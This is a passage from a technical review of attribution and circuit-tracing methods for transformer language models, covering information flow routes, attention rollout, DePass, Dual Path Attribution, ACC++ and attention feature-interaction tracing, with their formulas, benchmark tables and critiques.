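Ferrando and Voita first tested their routes on tasks that other researchers had studied with patching. On the indirect object task, they counted how often each head in GPT-2 small had at least one connection in the graph, using a threshold of 0.03. The routes consisted largely of heads from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified, but they also included several heads outside that circuit that were active on nearly every prompt.

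These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the counts for comparison prompts with three different names. So the extra heads appear to do general work that the model needs for both kinds of sentence. Heads that attend to the previous token were also active on both. The subtraction is useful, but it requires comparison prompts, which the method otherwise doesn't need.

On the greater-than task, the heads known from patching were again among the most important, along with many others. These known heads became less important when the start year in the comparison prompts ended in "00" instead of the usual "01". Ferrando and Voita attribute the difference to "01" still requiring a later end year, but "00" also requires one, so this doesn't explain the difference.

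The routes for both tasks were similar in OPT-125m, another small model with the same number of layers and heads. These results show only that the methods agree, because Ferrando and Voita did not test whether removing the connections they found changed the predictions.

"Information Flow Routes" compares its method's speed with ACDC's on the indirect object task, using 50 examples. It takes ACDC's time from Conmy and colleagues instead of rerunning it, so the roughly hundredfold speedup may partly reflect different hardware. The speedup still made it practical to study ordinary text in a larger model. The paper reports the importance of every head and MLP in Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences from C4, a collection of web text.

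Ferrando and Voita define previous-token heads as heads that put more than half their influence on the preceding token at least 70% of the time. These were almost always by far the most important heads in their layers. Other important heads, in the lower layers, combined the pieces of words that the tokeniser had split. The pattern of important components also depended on the input token. Function words such as prepositions formed separate clusters by part of speech, while nouns, verbs and other content words were mostly mixed together.

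The heads with the highest scores on addition problems had some of the lowest scores on C4 web text, and a different set of heads mattered for computer code. Addition and subtraction shared most of their important heads, though a few were active for only one. For the code and non-English heads, Ferrando and Voita also examined the value and output matrices to see which tokens each head could promote. Code heads promoted tokens such as "return", "Java" and "iOS", and non-English heads promoted words in several languages. This is stronger evidence of specialisation than the scores alone, because it comes from the weights and does not depend on the proximity formula.

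In one cluster, 823 of the 826 cases were the first full stop in a text. At these tokens, nearly all heads and MLPs contributed almost nothing, except in the first and last few layers. Ferrando and Voita describe the residual stream there as ignoring the blocks. Later tokens attended to the full stop much as they attended to the marker at the start of the text.

Scale may be part of the reason. If an early layer writes massive activations at the full stop, everything added later will look negligible. For example, adding $(0, 1)$ to $(1000, 1)$ gives $(1000, 2)$. The added vector supplies half of the second entry, but its importance is only about 0.001. Outliers influence Manhattan distance less than Euclidean length, but they still influence it.

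### Later uses of the routes

Meta released an interactive version of the method in the same year, *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024). The user can vary the threshold, then click on an arrow to see which head was mainly responsible for it, or on an MLP to see which neurons contributed most. Tufanov and colleagues tested the tool on models with up to 30 billion parameters. Varying the threshold is valuable because an explanation should not rely heavily on a connection that disappears at 0.05 and reappears at 0.04.

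Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, used the routes to study how a model's handling of facts changed during training. They took 40 saved versions of OLMo-7B, an open model, and traced its predictions on sentences such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024, while all 32 MLPs contributed. They set the cut-off for assigning a role to a component at 10% of the relevant tokens for heads and 90% for MLPs, but even with the higher cut-off, most MLPs counted as general-purpose. They warn that this may be because they treated each MLP, with its many neurons, as one unit.

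They also report that the method doesn't work on the Pythia models, whose layers run the attention block and the MLP in parallel. Information flow routes require a node between the two. But a parallel layer still adds both outputs to the residual stream, so a graph with one node per layer and the same scoring rule ought to work.

### A shorter search through attention alone

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Attention as a Routing Graph*, use a simpler search and then test its result by intervention. Their nodes are token positions, and an edge means that a particular head at one position attended to another. They ignore attention to the first token, where heads often put weight without moving much information, and attention from a token to itself. The score of an edge from position $j$ to position $i$ in head $h$ of layer $\ell$ is

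$$s = A[\ell, h, i, j]\;\lVert V[\ell, h, j] \rVert_2 ,$$

the attention weight times the length of the value vector, before the output matrix has transformed it. The search starts at the answer position, takes the 15 highest-scoring incoming edges, and moves to the positions they came from. It then does the same there, for four hops in total.

The search leaves out the MLPs. Its nodes also aren't tied to layers, and the published procedure does not require each hop to go to an earlier layer. It could follow a layer-3 edge back to a position and then choose a layer-9 edge into that position, even though information that arrives in layer 9 is too late to pass through the layer-3 edge. The result is therefore better understood as a set of edges that may matter than as a causal path.

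Manvi and Tajreen tested the set by zeroing the attention weights of its edges, rescaling the remaining weights, and measuring how far the score fell. For induction the score is the logit of the correct token, and for indirect object identification it is the difference between the logits of the two names. They compared the drop with the average for ten random sets of the same size, on 100 prompts for each combination of task and model. A prompt counts as a failure if removing the chosen edges lowered the score no more than removing random ones.

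| Task | Model | Average edges removed | Fall, chosen edges | Fall, random edges | Failures out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | GPT-2 Small | 71 | 4.42 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Induction | GPT-2 Medium | 61 | 1.51 | 0.00 | 19 |
| Induction | Pythia-410M | 59 | 2.27 | 0.03 | 11 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 195 | 5.30 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Medium | 192 | 3.06 | 0.01 | 12 |
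| Indirect object | Pythia-410M | 169 | 5.63 | 0.01 | 0 |

Finding the edges takes one forward pass, and the test takes about a dozen more, while patching every head in GPT-2 Small once takes 145 passes. Manvi and Tajreen made this comparison on only five prompts, but the number of passes depends mainly on the number of heads. They attribute the failures to paths longer than four hops, attention that has no effect on the answer, and strong edges that lead to an irrelevant token.

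The set usually includes some of the heads known from earlier work on induction, but others appear only sometimes, so the set doesn't recover the whole circuit. Taking 5 edges at each step gave unreliable results, but taking 10 or more worked. In GPT-2 Small, edges from the early layers alone accounted for most of the effect, and edges from the late layers alone failed. Including the length of the value vector improved the ranking only slightly over attention weights alone, perhaps because the search already excludes the first token, where a large weight is often misleading.

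The random comparison is much too easy to beat. Manvi and Tajreen point out that they choose the random edges uniformly, so the edges selected by their search carry far more attention. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on one token and 0.01 on each of ten others. The search will tend to select the 0.9 edge, while a random choice will land on a 0.01 edge ten times out of eleven. Removing the 0.9 edge would disrupt the head whether or not that edge lay on a route to the answer. They expect the gap between selected and random edges to shrink if both sets carry equal attention, but they did not measure by how much.

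The chosen edges also have an advantage because the first 15 all end at the answer position, where the model makes its prediction, while most random edges end elsewhere. Comparing the chosen edges with others that carry as much attention into the same positions would show how much of the 4.33-logit gap for induction in GPT-2 Small comes from picking the right edges.

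## Carrying each source's share through all the layers

A backward search drops weak parents at every node, so the graph can omit a source that acts through many small contributions. The alternative is to label the sources, usually the input tokens, at the start and track how much of every later vector came from each one. This method tracks every source up to the last layer, so it needs no threshold.

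### Attention rollout

The simplest account keeps one number for each source at each position. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, call their version attention rollout. They average the attention weights of all heads in a layer to get a matrix $W_\ell$, mix it half and half with the identity matrix $I$ to represent what each position carries over in the residual stream, and multiply the layers together:

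$$R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1, \qquad A_\ell = \tfrac12 W_\ell + \tfrac12 I .$$

The entry of $R$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is token $j$'s share of position $i$. Suppose that in a two-token text, the second position's attention weight on the first token is 0.6 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2. Halving these gives 0.3 and 0.1, so the first token's share of the second position is 0.3 after layer 1 and $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.37$ after layer 2.

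Abnar and Zuidema trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured how much the prediction changed. Across 2,000 sentences, rollout had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with these changes, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights. On a pretrained model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, they compared rollout with input gradients instead and found a correlation of only 0.13.

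Neither model had the mask that stops language models such as GPT-2 from attending to later tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warn that with this mask, rollout will favour the earliest tokens. As in the example above, the first position can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches the first token stays there. If the second position gave the first a weight of 0.3 in every layer, the second token's share of its own position would be $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, after ten layers, regardless of what the vectors contained.

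Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs, assumes that the residual stream always supplies half of each layer's output, and has no negative weights, so it can't show a token counting against a prediction. People still use it; *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), for example, applies it to regression models, with the caveat that it describes propagation through attention, not the exact evolution of the hidden states.

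### Replacing the numbers with vectors

Better weights can fix some of this. ALTI, for example, multiplies its distance-based scores through the layers in the same way. But *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) argues that any such method loses information when it reduces a vector to one number. If a token contributed $(1, 0)$ to some position and the next head reads only the second entry, the head passes on nothing from that token, but rollout still passes on a share.

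DecompX therefore keeps a whole vector $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ for each input token $k$ at each position $i$, with $x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}$. It applies the recorded attention weights and normalisation divisors to each vector separately. At a neuron, DecompX divides the recorded output by the recorded input and multiplies each token's part of the input by this ratio. The resulting parts add up to the neuron's output, and a token that lowered the neuron's input gets a negative part.

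Modarressi and colleagues built this for BERT-style classifiers. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) decomposes the final vectors of models that predict the next word. Oh and Schuler found that these models rely mainly on words that often occur together, and less on syntax or on which words refer to the same thing.

### How DePass divides the forward pass

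DePass (Hong et al., NeurIPS 2025) extends the idea to sources of any kind. The user can split the residual stream by input token, attention head, or neuron, or into the part along a chosen direction and the rest. When the sources are input tokens, source $m$ starts with the whole embedding at position $m$ and zeros everywhere else.

Write $h_{i,m}$ for source $m$'s part of the vector at position $i$. DePass freezes the normalisation divisors and attention weights and passes each part through separately, so the parts keep adding up to the recorded vector. At the MLP, let $f_k$ be the weights into neuron $k$, $n_{i,k}$ its recorded value and $v_k$ the vector it writes. Source $m$ receives

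$$\sum_k \alpha_{i,m,k}\, n_{i,k}\, v_k, \qquad \alpha_{i,m,k} = \frac{\exp(f_k \cdot h_{i,m})}{\sum_{m'} \exp(f_k \cdot h_{i,m'})} .$$

This is a softmax over the sources' pushes on the neuron. The shares $\alpha$ add up to one, so the parts add up to exactly the recorded vector in every layer. Random shares that add up to one would also give this result.

After the last layer, direct logit attribution converts each source's share into a contribution to a token's logit. For "The capital of France is", the contributions to "Paris" are 8.94 from "capital", 5.06 from "France" and at most 1.20 from each of the others. "Capital" contributes the most, although it presumably also raises the logits of "Rome" and "Madrid".

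### The softmax rule

If a ReLU neuron has two sources, one pushing it by +2 and the other by −1, it outputs 1. DePass divides this output between the sources in proportion to $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, so they receive 95% and 5%. The second source halved the output, which would have been 2 without it, but is still assigned a positive share. If the neuron promotes the right answer, DePass therefore counts the second source as supporting that answer.

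A source that contributes zero still gets a share, because $e^0 = 1$. If one source contributes +2 and 99 contribute zero, the first gets $7.39/106.39$, or 7%, and the other 99 split the remaining 93%. The published formula sums over all sources, so as written it also gives tokens a share of neurons at earlier positions, which they cannot have influenced. Code can prevent this by skipping tokens that come after the neuron.

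Hong and colleagues compare softmax with two other rules on Llama 2 7B, using the Known 1000 dataset of factual sentences. One rule subtracts the smallest push from every push and then divides by the total. The other divides the output in proportion to the pushes. The table gives the shares for the +2 and −1 example, followed by the average change in the right answer's probability in two masking tests.

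| Rule | Share for +2 | Share for −1 | Change after masking the top 10% of tokens (higher is better) | Change when only the top 50% remain (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95% | 5% | 80.8% | 81.6% |
| Subtract the smallest push | 100% | 0% | 64.8% | 87.7% |
| Proportional | 200% | −100% | 59.4% | 92.3% |

The proportional rule is the only one that gives the opposing source a negative share, and it performs worst. Hong and colleagues conclude that softmax works in practice despite its "heuristic origin". Its shares always lie between zero and one, so it can't create the large positive and negative terms that the proportional rule can accumulate over dozens of layers. This may be why it ranks tokens better. But the tests measure only the final ranking of tokens, not whether the shares at any one neuron are right, which matters for drawing those shares as arrows.

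### Memory

For $N$ positions, $M$ sources and vectors with $D$ entries, DePass stores $N \times M \times D$ numbers per layer, while the ordinary forward pass stores $N \times D$. For a 1,000-token prompt with each token as a source and 4,096 entries per vector, DePass stores 4.1 billion numbers per layer, or about 8 GB at two bytes each. Llama 3.1 8B has about 14,000 neurons in each MLP, so tracking every neuron of one layer on the same prompt would take about 115 GB. In practice one has to handle the sources in batches, repeating the decomposed pass for each one.

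### Masking misleading text

The main practical test of DePass uses prompts that contain a false statement, such as that the mother tongue of Go Hyeon-jeong, a Korean speaker, is French, followed by a question. Hong and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise untruthful text from the residual stream. An earlier method, TACS, removes the tokens where the classifiers detect untruthfulness. DePass traces the vectors at those positions back to the input and removes the same number of tokens, choosing those that contributed most to the untruthful signal.

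On the CounterFact dataset, the false statements cut the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 57.52% to 10.16%. Removing tokens with TACS raised it to 25.68%, recovering 33% of the loss, while DePass raised it to 43.13%, recovering 70%. The gap makes sense if false information spreads to later positions, since removing a later token leaves the original false word in place.

DePass beat TACS in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions are on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, converted to multiple choice for this experiment. TACS reached 60.10% and DePass 51.90% with Qwen2 1.5B, and 68.42% and 64.87% with Qwen2 7B. The experiment didn't test another attribution method on the same signal, so part of the gain may come from tracing the signal back to the input at all, rather than from how DePass traces it.

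### Sending the target backward

Jantsch and colleagues reverse the procedure in Dual Path Attribution (ICML 2026), which they have since renamed Layer-wise Target Propagation. They start from the unembedding direction $t$ of the predicted token and carry it back through the frozen network. This gives an "effective target" at each position in each layer, the direction in which a vector written there would raise the token's logit. The score of any head, neuron or embedding is the dot product of its recorded output with the effective target at that point.

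The "dual path" is clearest in the SwiGLU MLPs of Llama and similar models. Let $x$ be the normalised input, $p = x \cdot w_G$ the gate's input, $a$ the gate's value after the Swish function, and $u = x \cdot w_U$ the value it multiplies. If the neuron writes the vector $w_D$, its contribution to the target is $a\,u\,\lambda$, with $\lambda = w_D \cdot t$. The method adds this vector to the effective target:

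$$\tfrac12\, a\,\lambda\, w_U + \tfrac12\, u\,\tfrac{a}{p}\,\lambda\, w_G .$$

The first term holds the gate fixed and follows the content, and the second does the reverse. Each term's dot product with $x$ is $\tfrac12 a u \lambda$, so together they add up to the neuron's contribution. If $a = 3$, $u = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$, each path receives 6 of the 12. The method treats attention heads similarly, with half the weight on the values and a quarter each on the queries and keys.

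The equal weights are a compromise. In a test on Known 1000, rankings of input tokens were best with 50–70% of the weight on content, while rankings of individual components were best with about 20%. If one division were correct, the best weights should not depend on what is being ranked.

The approximation for the query and key paths also loses part of the total. Jantsch and colleagues report a normalised gap of 0.73 between the sum of the input scores and the logit, whereas DePass has no gap by construction. They describe the loss of about 2.3% per layer as small, but over 32 layers it adds up to roughly the whole gap.

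### Accuracy and cost

To compare methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Jantsch and colleagues masked increasing numbers of the highest-scoring input tokens, then repeated the test keeping only those tokens. Each time, they recorded the percentage of the right answer's original probability that remained. The table gives the average with the top tokens kept minus the average with them masked, so higher is better.

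| Method | Known 1000 (facts) | SQuAD (questions about a passage) | IMDb (film reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual Path Attribution | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |
| Average attention from the last token | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Information flow routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
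| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |

Dual Path Attribution does best on all three datasets, but on SQuAD it barely beats plain attention weights, probably because the last token attends directly to the answer in the passage. DePass does worse than plain attention on all three. In Hong and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 13B, though, DePass was better than plain attention at finding tokens whose removal hurts the prediction and slightly worse at finding tokens that suffice for it. Rollout and information flow routes both do worse than random on Known 1000. Neither method's scores depend on the predicted token, so they would be the same for "Paris" as for "known".

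In the same test with heads and neurons instead of tokens, Dual Path Attribution scored 123.50 on Known 1000, and the best alternative scored 92.77. A score above 100 means that the model was often more confident in the right answer with only the top components than with all of them, because the components that opposed the answer were missing. So a method can score well by finding components that push towards the answer, even if those components alone behave quite differently from the full model. On indirect object identification, Dual Path Attribution scored 86.87, lower than the 92.92 from simply ranking attention heads by the size of their activations.

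A comparison with patching is more informative. Jantsch and colleagues patched each of the model's 1,024 heads on 200 of these sentences. The correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.80, and the two top-20 lists shared 14 heads, so the method can find most of the important heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise.

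It is also faster than patching and DePass. The SQuAD runs took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for patching and 5,452 for DePass, with similar peak memory. The gap was smaller on the short Known 1000 prompts, where it took 5 seconds and the others took about 15 each.

### What each direction can answer

If both directions used the same frozen linear map $J$ from a source to the final vector, they would give the same score. For a source vector $c$ and a target direction $t$,

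$$t \cdot (J c) = (J^{\top} t) \cdot c .$$

The forward method computes $Jc$ with one vector per source and can use the result for any target, while the backward method computes $J^{\top} t$ with one vector per target and can use the result for any source. One backward pass is enough to find which of a million neurons raised the logit of "Paris". Carrying the tokens' shares forward takes less computation when there are many targets to explain, such as every feature at every position in a layer.

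Hong and colleagues demonstrate the forward direction on a feature for climate change in Llama 3.1 8B. In a sentence about "climate change and urban planning", the feature's activation was 15.69 at the word "change". "Climate" contributed 16.50, "change" itself 0.56, and a few other words had small or negative contributions. The same pass also gives the contributions to the feature's activation at "environmental", 20 tokens later, which again come mostly from "climate". A backward method would need a separate pass for each activation.

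Carrying vectors forward also shows what a source turned into, which a backward score cannot show because it is a single number per source. Hong and colleagues split the residual stream at layer 15 into a part that identifies the language of the text and the rest, carried both to the end, and read them with the unembedding matrix. For a question about a Dutch mathematician's native language, the language part gave words such as "nicht" and "keine" when the prompt was in German. The rest gave "Dutch" or "Holland" for prompts in English, French and German.

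DePass itself doesn't satisfy the equation, because its softmax shares depend on how the user divides the sources. In a prompt about the actress Danielle Darrieux, the three tokens of her surname contribute 2.00, 2.69 and 1.36 when DePass tracks them separately, for a total of 6.05. When DePass tracks the three tokens as one source, they contribute 4.12. A fixed linear map would give the same total both ways. Anyone who compares DePass scores therefore has to divide the prompt the same way each time.

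DePass and Dual Path Attribution give a source's total contribution to the output over all routes, but not the individual routes. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) works backward through a single forward pass, without gradients, and records each component along the way, producing a set of named paths with a score for each. The trace can start from any head or MLP as well as from the output, so it can also show what fed a particular head. On GPT-2 small, though, first-layer components scored high whether or not the prompt contained the indirect object task. Chen and colleagues could recognise this only by comparing the scores with those on matched control prompts, where the scores of the heads known to perform the task fell sharply and those of the first layer hardly changed.

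## Tracing why attention looked where it did

A graph with frozen attention weights can show what a head copied from an earlier token, but not why the head attended to that token. For some prompts, choosing the token is most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic found many cases where this omission made their graphs "essentially useless", and they describe two in detail.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has arrows running directly from features at the first "Sally" to the output, so it shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show how the model picked out "Sally", rather than "loved" or "visiting", as the word that had followed "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues call this a kind of regression, since researchers had already explained induction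 in small models with older methods.

In the other case, the prompt asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B and the tokens just after it, but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Working by hand, the researchers found three features that are active on correct answers, and interventions showed that the model's choice depended on them. The researchers could only guess how these features directed attention to the right option.

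### Splitting an attention score

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces why an attention head attends to a particular token. Its method, ACC++, works on the original model and needs no second prompt. ACC++ is named after "attention-causal communication", the term *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced for information that earlier components write into tokens, causing a later head to attend to them.

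Before the softmax, a head's score for reading from position $j$ while at position $i$ is the dot product of a query and a key. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce them, the score is

$$e_{ij} = x_i\,\Omega\,x_j^{\top}, \qquad \Omega = W_Q W_K^{\top}.$$

This is a bilinear form, which means that it is linear in $x_i$ when $x_j$ stays fixed, and the reverse. A singular value decomposition then splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions, $u_k$ on the query side and $v_k$ on the key side, each pair with a strength $\sigma_k$:

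$$e_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)\,(x_j \cdot v_k).$$

For each pair, the head attends more strongly when the reading token has a large component along $u_k$ and the source token has a large component along $v_k$. A GPT-2 small head has 64 of these pairs. Many models add bias terms to the queries and keys, or rotate the queries and keys according to token position. ACC++ moves these adjustments into the token vectors so that one decomposition per head is enough.

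Since $x_i$ is a sum of outputs $o_c$ from earlier components, ACC++ treats each pair of component and channel as a candidate. Each candidate contributes $\sigma_k (o_c \cdot u_k)(x_j \cdot v_k)$ to the score of source token $j$, and these contributions add up exactly to the score. For a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small, 144 earlier outputs and 64 channels make 9,216 candidates. ACC++ does the same for the key side, where a candidate is what one component writes along $v_k$ at all source positions.

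### Why the softmax matters

A large contribution to a score may not affect where an attention head attends, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a head can attend to "Mary" or "John", and three candidates contribute to its scores. Without the usual scaling, the scores total 6 for "Mary" and 4 for "John", so "Mary" gets 88% of the attention.

| Candidate | Adds to "Mary" | Adds to "John" | Weight on "Mary" without it | Integrated gradients score |
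|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours any name | 5 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Favours "Mary" | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Opposes "John" | 0 | −1 | 0.73 | 0.19 |

The first candidate supplies five of the six points for "Mary" but has no effect on the choice between the names. The third adds nothing to the score for "Mary" but affects the choice as much as the second does.

ACC++ gets the scores in the last column by applying integrated gradients to the chosen attention weight, with all the attention scores at zero as the baseline. If a candidate contributes $C_m$ to the score of token $m$, and $p_m(t)$ is that token's attention weight when the scores are at a fraction $t$ of their full size, the candidate's importance for attention to token $j$ is

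$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{R}}\int_0^1 p_j(t)\Big(C_j - \sum_{m \le i} p_m(t)\,C_m\Big)\,dt .$$

Here $R$ is the number of channels, and dividing by $\sqrt{R}$ is the usual scaling. The bracket compares the candidate's contribution to the chosen token with its average contribution to all available tokens, weighted by the attention each receives.

The original ACC also accounted for competition between tokens, but less accurately. According to Franco and Crovella's poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, it compared a token's score with the plain average of the other tokens' scores. If the example had eight more tokens, each with a score of −6, a component that lowered all eight scores by another 9 points would lower the average score of the tokens competing with "Mary" by 8. The component would look very important, but the weight on "Mary" would stay at 88% because the eight tokens already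 had almost no weight.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) describes an earlier method that also uses singular vectors. The method traces only positive contributions to the attention score, and only in heads that put at least half their attention on one token. The paper found that strongly negative contributions help determine when a head does not attend, so the method misses part of what controls attention.

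### Removing candidates and moving upstream

ACC++ removes the highest-ranked candidate, recalculates the attention weight and repeats this until the weight falls below a threshold of $k/n$. Here $n$ is the number of tokens the head can attend to, and $k$ is between 1.5 and 2.5. With 20 tokens and $k = 2.5$, a 90% attention weight on "Mary" would have to fall below 12.5%. Removing candidates always brings the weight below the threshold eventually, because with none left every token would receive an equal 5%. The removed candidates, which Franco and colleagues call signals, become arrows into the head.

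This procedure stops once it has found enough signals that removing them breaks the attention, so the graph omits lower-ranked candidates even if they also helped. The set may not be the smallest possible, because ACC++ ranks the candidates once and doesn't update the ranking as it removes them. The removals are arithmetic on one head's recorded scores, so they don't change anything between the earlier component and the head, as actually ablating that component would.

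To build the whole graph, ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit. For each attention head among them, it finds the signals that caused the head to attend where it did. It then moves to the heads that wrote those signals and repeats the process until no signals are left to explain. Tracing a prompt took 5 to 10 seconds on CPUs for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, and about a minute on a GPU for Gemma-2 2B.

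The graphs are much smaller than those of the original ACC, especially for the largest model. The table gives the average number of edges.

| Task | Model | ACC | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | 594 | 81 |
| Gendered pronouns | Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 |

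A smaller graph is an improvement only if the missing edges were unimportant. The new graphs match circuits from earlier research about as well as the old ones did, which suggests that most of the missing edges were noise.

ACC++ has the opposite gap to frozen-attention graphs. Its arrows into a head explain where the head attended, but not how the content it copied got there. It also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. In one example, the prompt is the English sentence "Mary gave me a book and a card", followed by its French translation, cut off after "une". Gemma-2 2B predicts "carte", the French for "card", with 99% probability. Two heads in the graph attend from "une" to the English word "card", and together they supply 4.09 of the 21.93 logit units that the trace assigns to "carte". Four MLPs supply two thirds of the total. Deleting the English sentence cuts the probability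 to about 8%, but the graph can't show how much of the MLPs' output depended on that sentence.

### Describing the signals

Franco and colleagues used language models to describe the signals in words. For each signal, they collected the 40 pairs of tokens that matched it best in a sample of ordinary text and code, and asked a model what the pairs had in common. A different model then judged whether the description fitted 20 of these pairs and 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the top pairs than for the random ones, after correcting for the large number of tests. By this standard, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

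The standard is fairly low. A description that fits 17 of the 20 top examples and 9 of the 20 random ones would normally pass, with a p-value of about 0.009, even though it fits nearly half of the random text. Its accuracy would be 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The median accuracy was 70% in GPT-2 Small and 60% in Gemma. In earlier work, the median was 76% for features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary models trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features. The signals had no such training, so 70% is a good result for GPT-2, but most of the descriptions in the largest model are unreliable.

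### Circuits that change with the prompt

Because ACC++ makes a separate graph for every prompt, researchers can check whether a model always solves a task the same way. Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts for the indirect object task, with 15 wordings and two orders for the names. They measured how many edge-channel combinations each pair of graphs shared, and grouped similar graphs.

GPT-2 Small's graphs formed two clean clusters, split by which name came first. Pythia-160M's graphs formed many small clusters that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order. Gemma-2 2B's graphs did not divide cleanly by name order or wording. The clusters were clearer when the comparison included the channels as well as the heads and MLPs, so the graphs differ partly in what the same components send each other.

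For example, one head in GPT-2 Small copies the answer to the end of the sentence. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the labelling model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", which draws attention to "Kelly" and away from "Jack". In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right answer is the first of the pair, so this can't work. The copying head instead receives signals with more general descriptions, about repeated and parallel structures. The evidence for the label "second item" comes largely from text such as computer code that assigns `x` and then `y`, so it is plausible that the signal is about order and has little to do with names.

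Franco and colleagues found a similar pattern across languages in mGPT, a multilingual model. Prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used mostly the same components, but among prompts with the same name order, the signals differed by language. Languages with more similar grammar had more similar graphs, with a correlation of 0.83 between grammatical distance and graph distance. That correlation is based on only six pairs of languages, and they call the result suggestive.

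Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads that GPT-2 small uses for the indirect object task. A single circuit for this task is partly an average over prompts that the model handles in different ways.

### From attention to the answer

ACC++ selects signals that were necessary for a head to attend where it did. The head's attention may still have made no difference to the model's answer, because the head may have copied something irrelevant or another head may have made up for its absence.

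Franco and colleagues separately tested whether the selected signals affect the answer by ablating and boosting some of them in the indirect object task. This changed the models' performance more than doing the same to random signals. The vectors barely changed, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 before and after, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the effect. This is good evidence that many of the signals matter for the answer. But random signals are an easy baseline to beat, as random edges were for Manvi and Tajreen, and the experiment doesn't test whether the graph contains everything the model needed.

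### Attributing scores to pairs of features

Anthropic's researchers returned to their two failures in July 2025. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the same bilinear form but divide the token vectors into learned features instead of component outputs. Let $f_m$ be the direction of feature $m$, with activation $\alpha_m$ at the reading position and $\beta_m$ at the source position. The attention score is then a sum over pairs:

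$$e_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n \alpha_m\,\beta_n\,\big(f_m\,\Omega\,f_n^{\top}\big).$$

Each sum also includes a constant bias term and an error term for the part of the vector that the features don't reconstruct. The method ranks the pairs by size, so a researcher can see which query feature matched which key feature. It also calculates how much each head contributed to each arrow of an attribution graph, a recorded graph whose nodes are features. This shows which heads are worth examining.

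For "Aunt Sally", the heads that brought "Sally" to the end of the prompt attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by attending from "Sally" back to "Aunt", matching a feature for first names with a feature for titles that come before names. Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from the attention score calculation alone, and only in the 3–10% of heads that contributed most to the arrow. Claude stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, so other heads had probably been compensating.

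In the multiple-choice question, the important heads matched "correct answer" features at the source with a constant bias at the reading position and with features there indicating that the model should answer a multiple-choice question. Moving the "correct answer" feature from option B to another option changed Claude's answer. This explains how the model found the right option, but not how it worked out that 1945 was right. Features for 1945 and for the end of the war seem to be involved, but error terms hide the rest of the computation.

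In another example, nearly all the information is in the attention. Claude answers "Yes" to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if the colour is red. The graphs made with attention frozen are puzzling because similar features at "banana" lead to a feature for plausible properties in one and a feature for discordant statements in the other. Kamath and colleagues found that different heads carry these two connections. One group attends to "banana" when the colour matches and the other when it doesn't, and each group contributes to the corresponding feature. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side was enough to change "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear sign that Claude first recalls that bananas are yellow and then compares the colours. The same heads also seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

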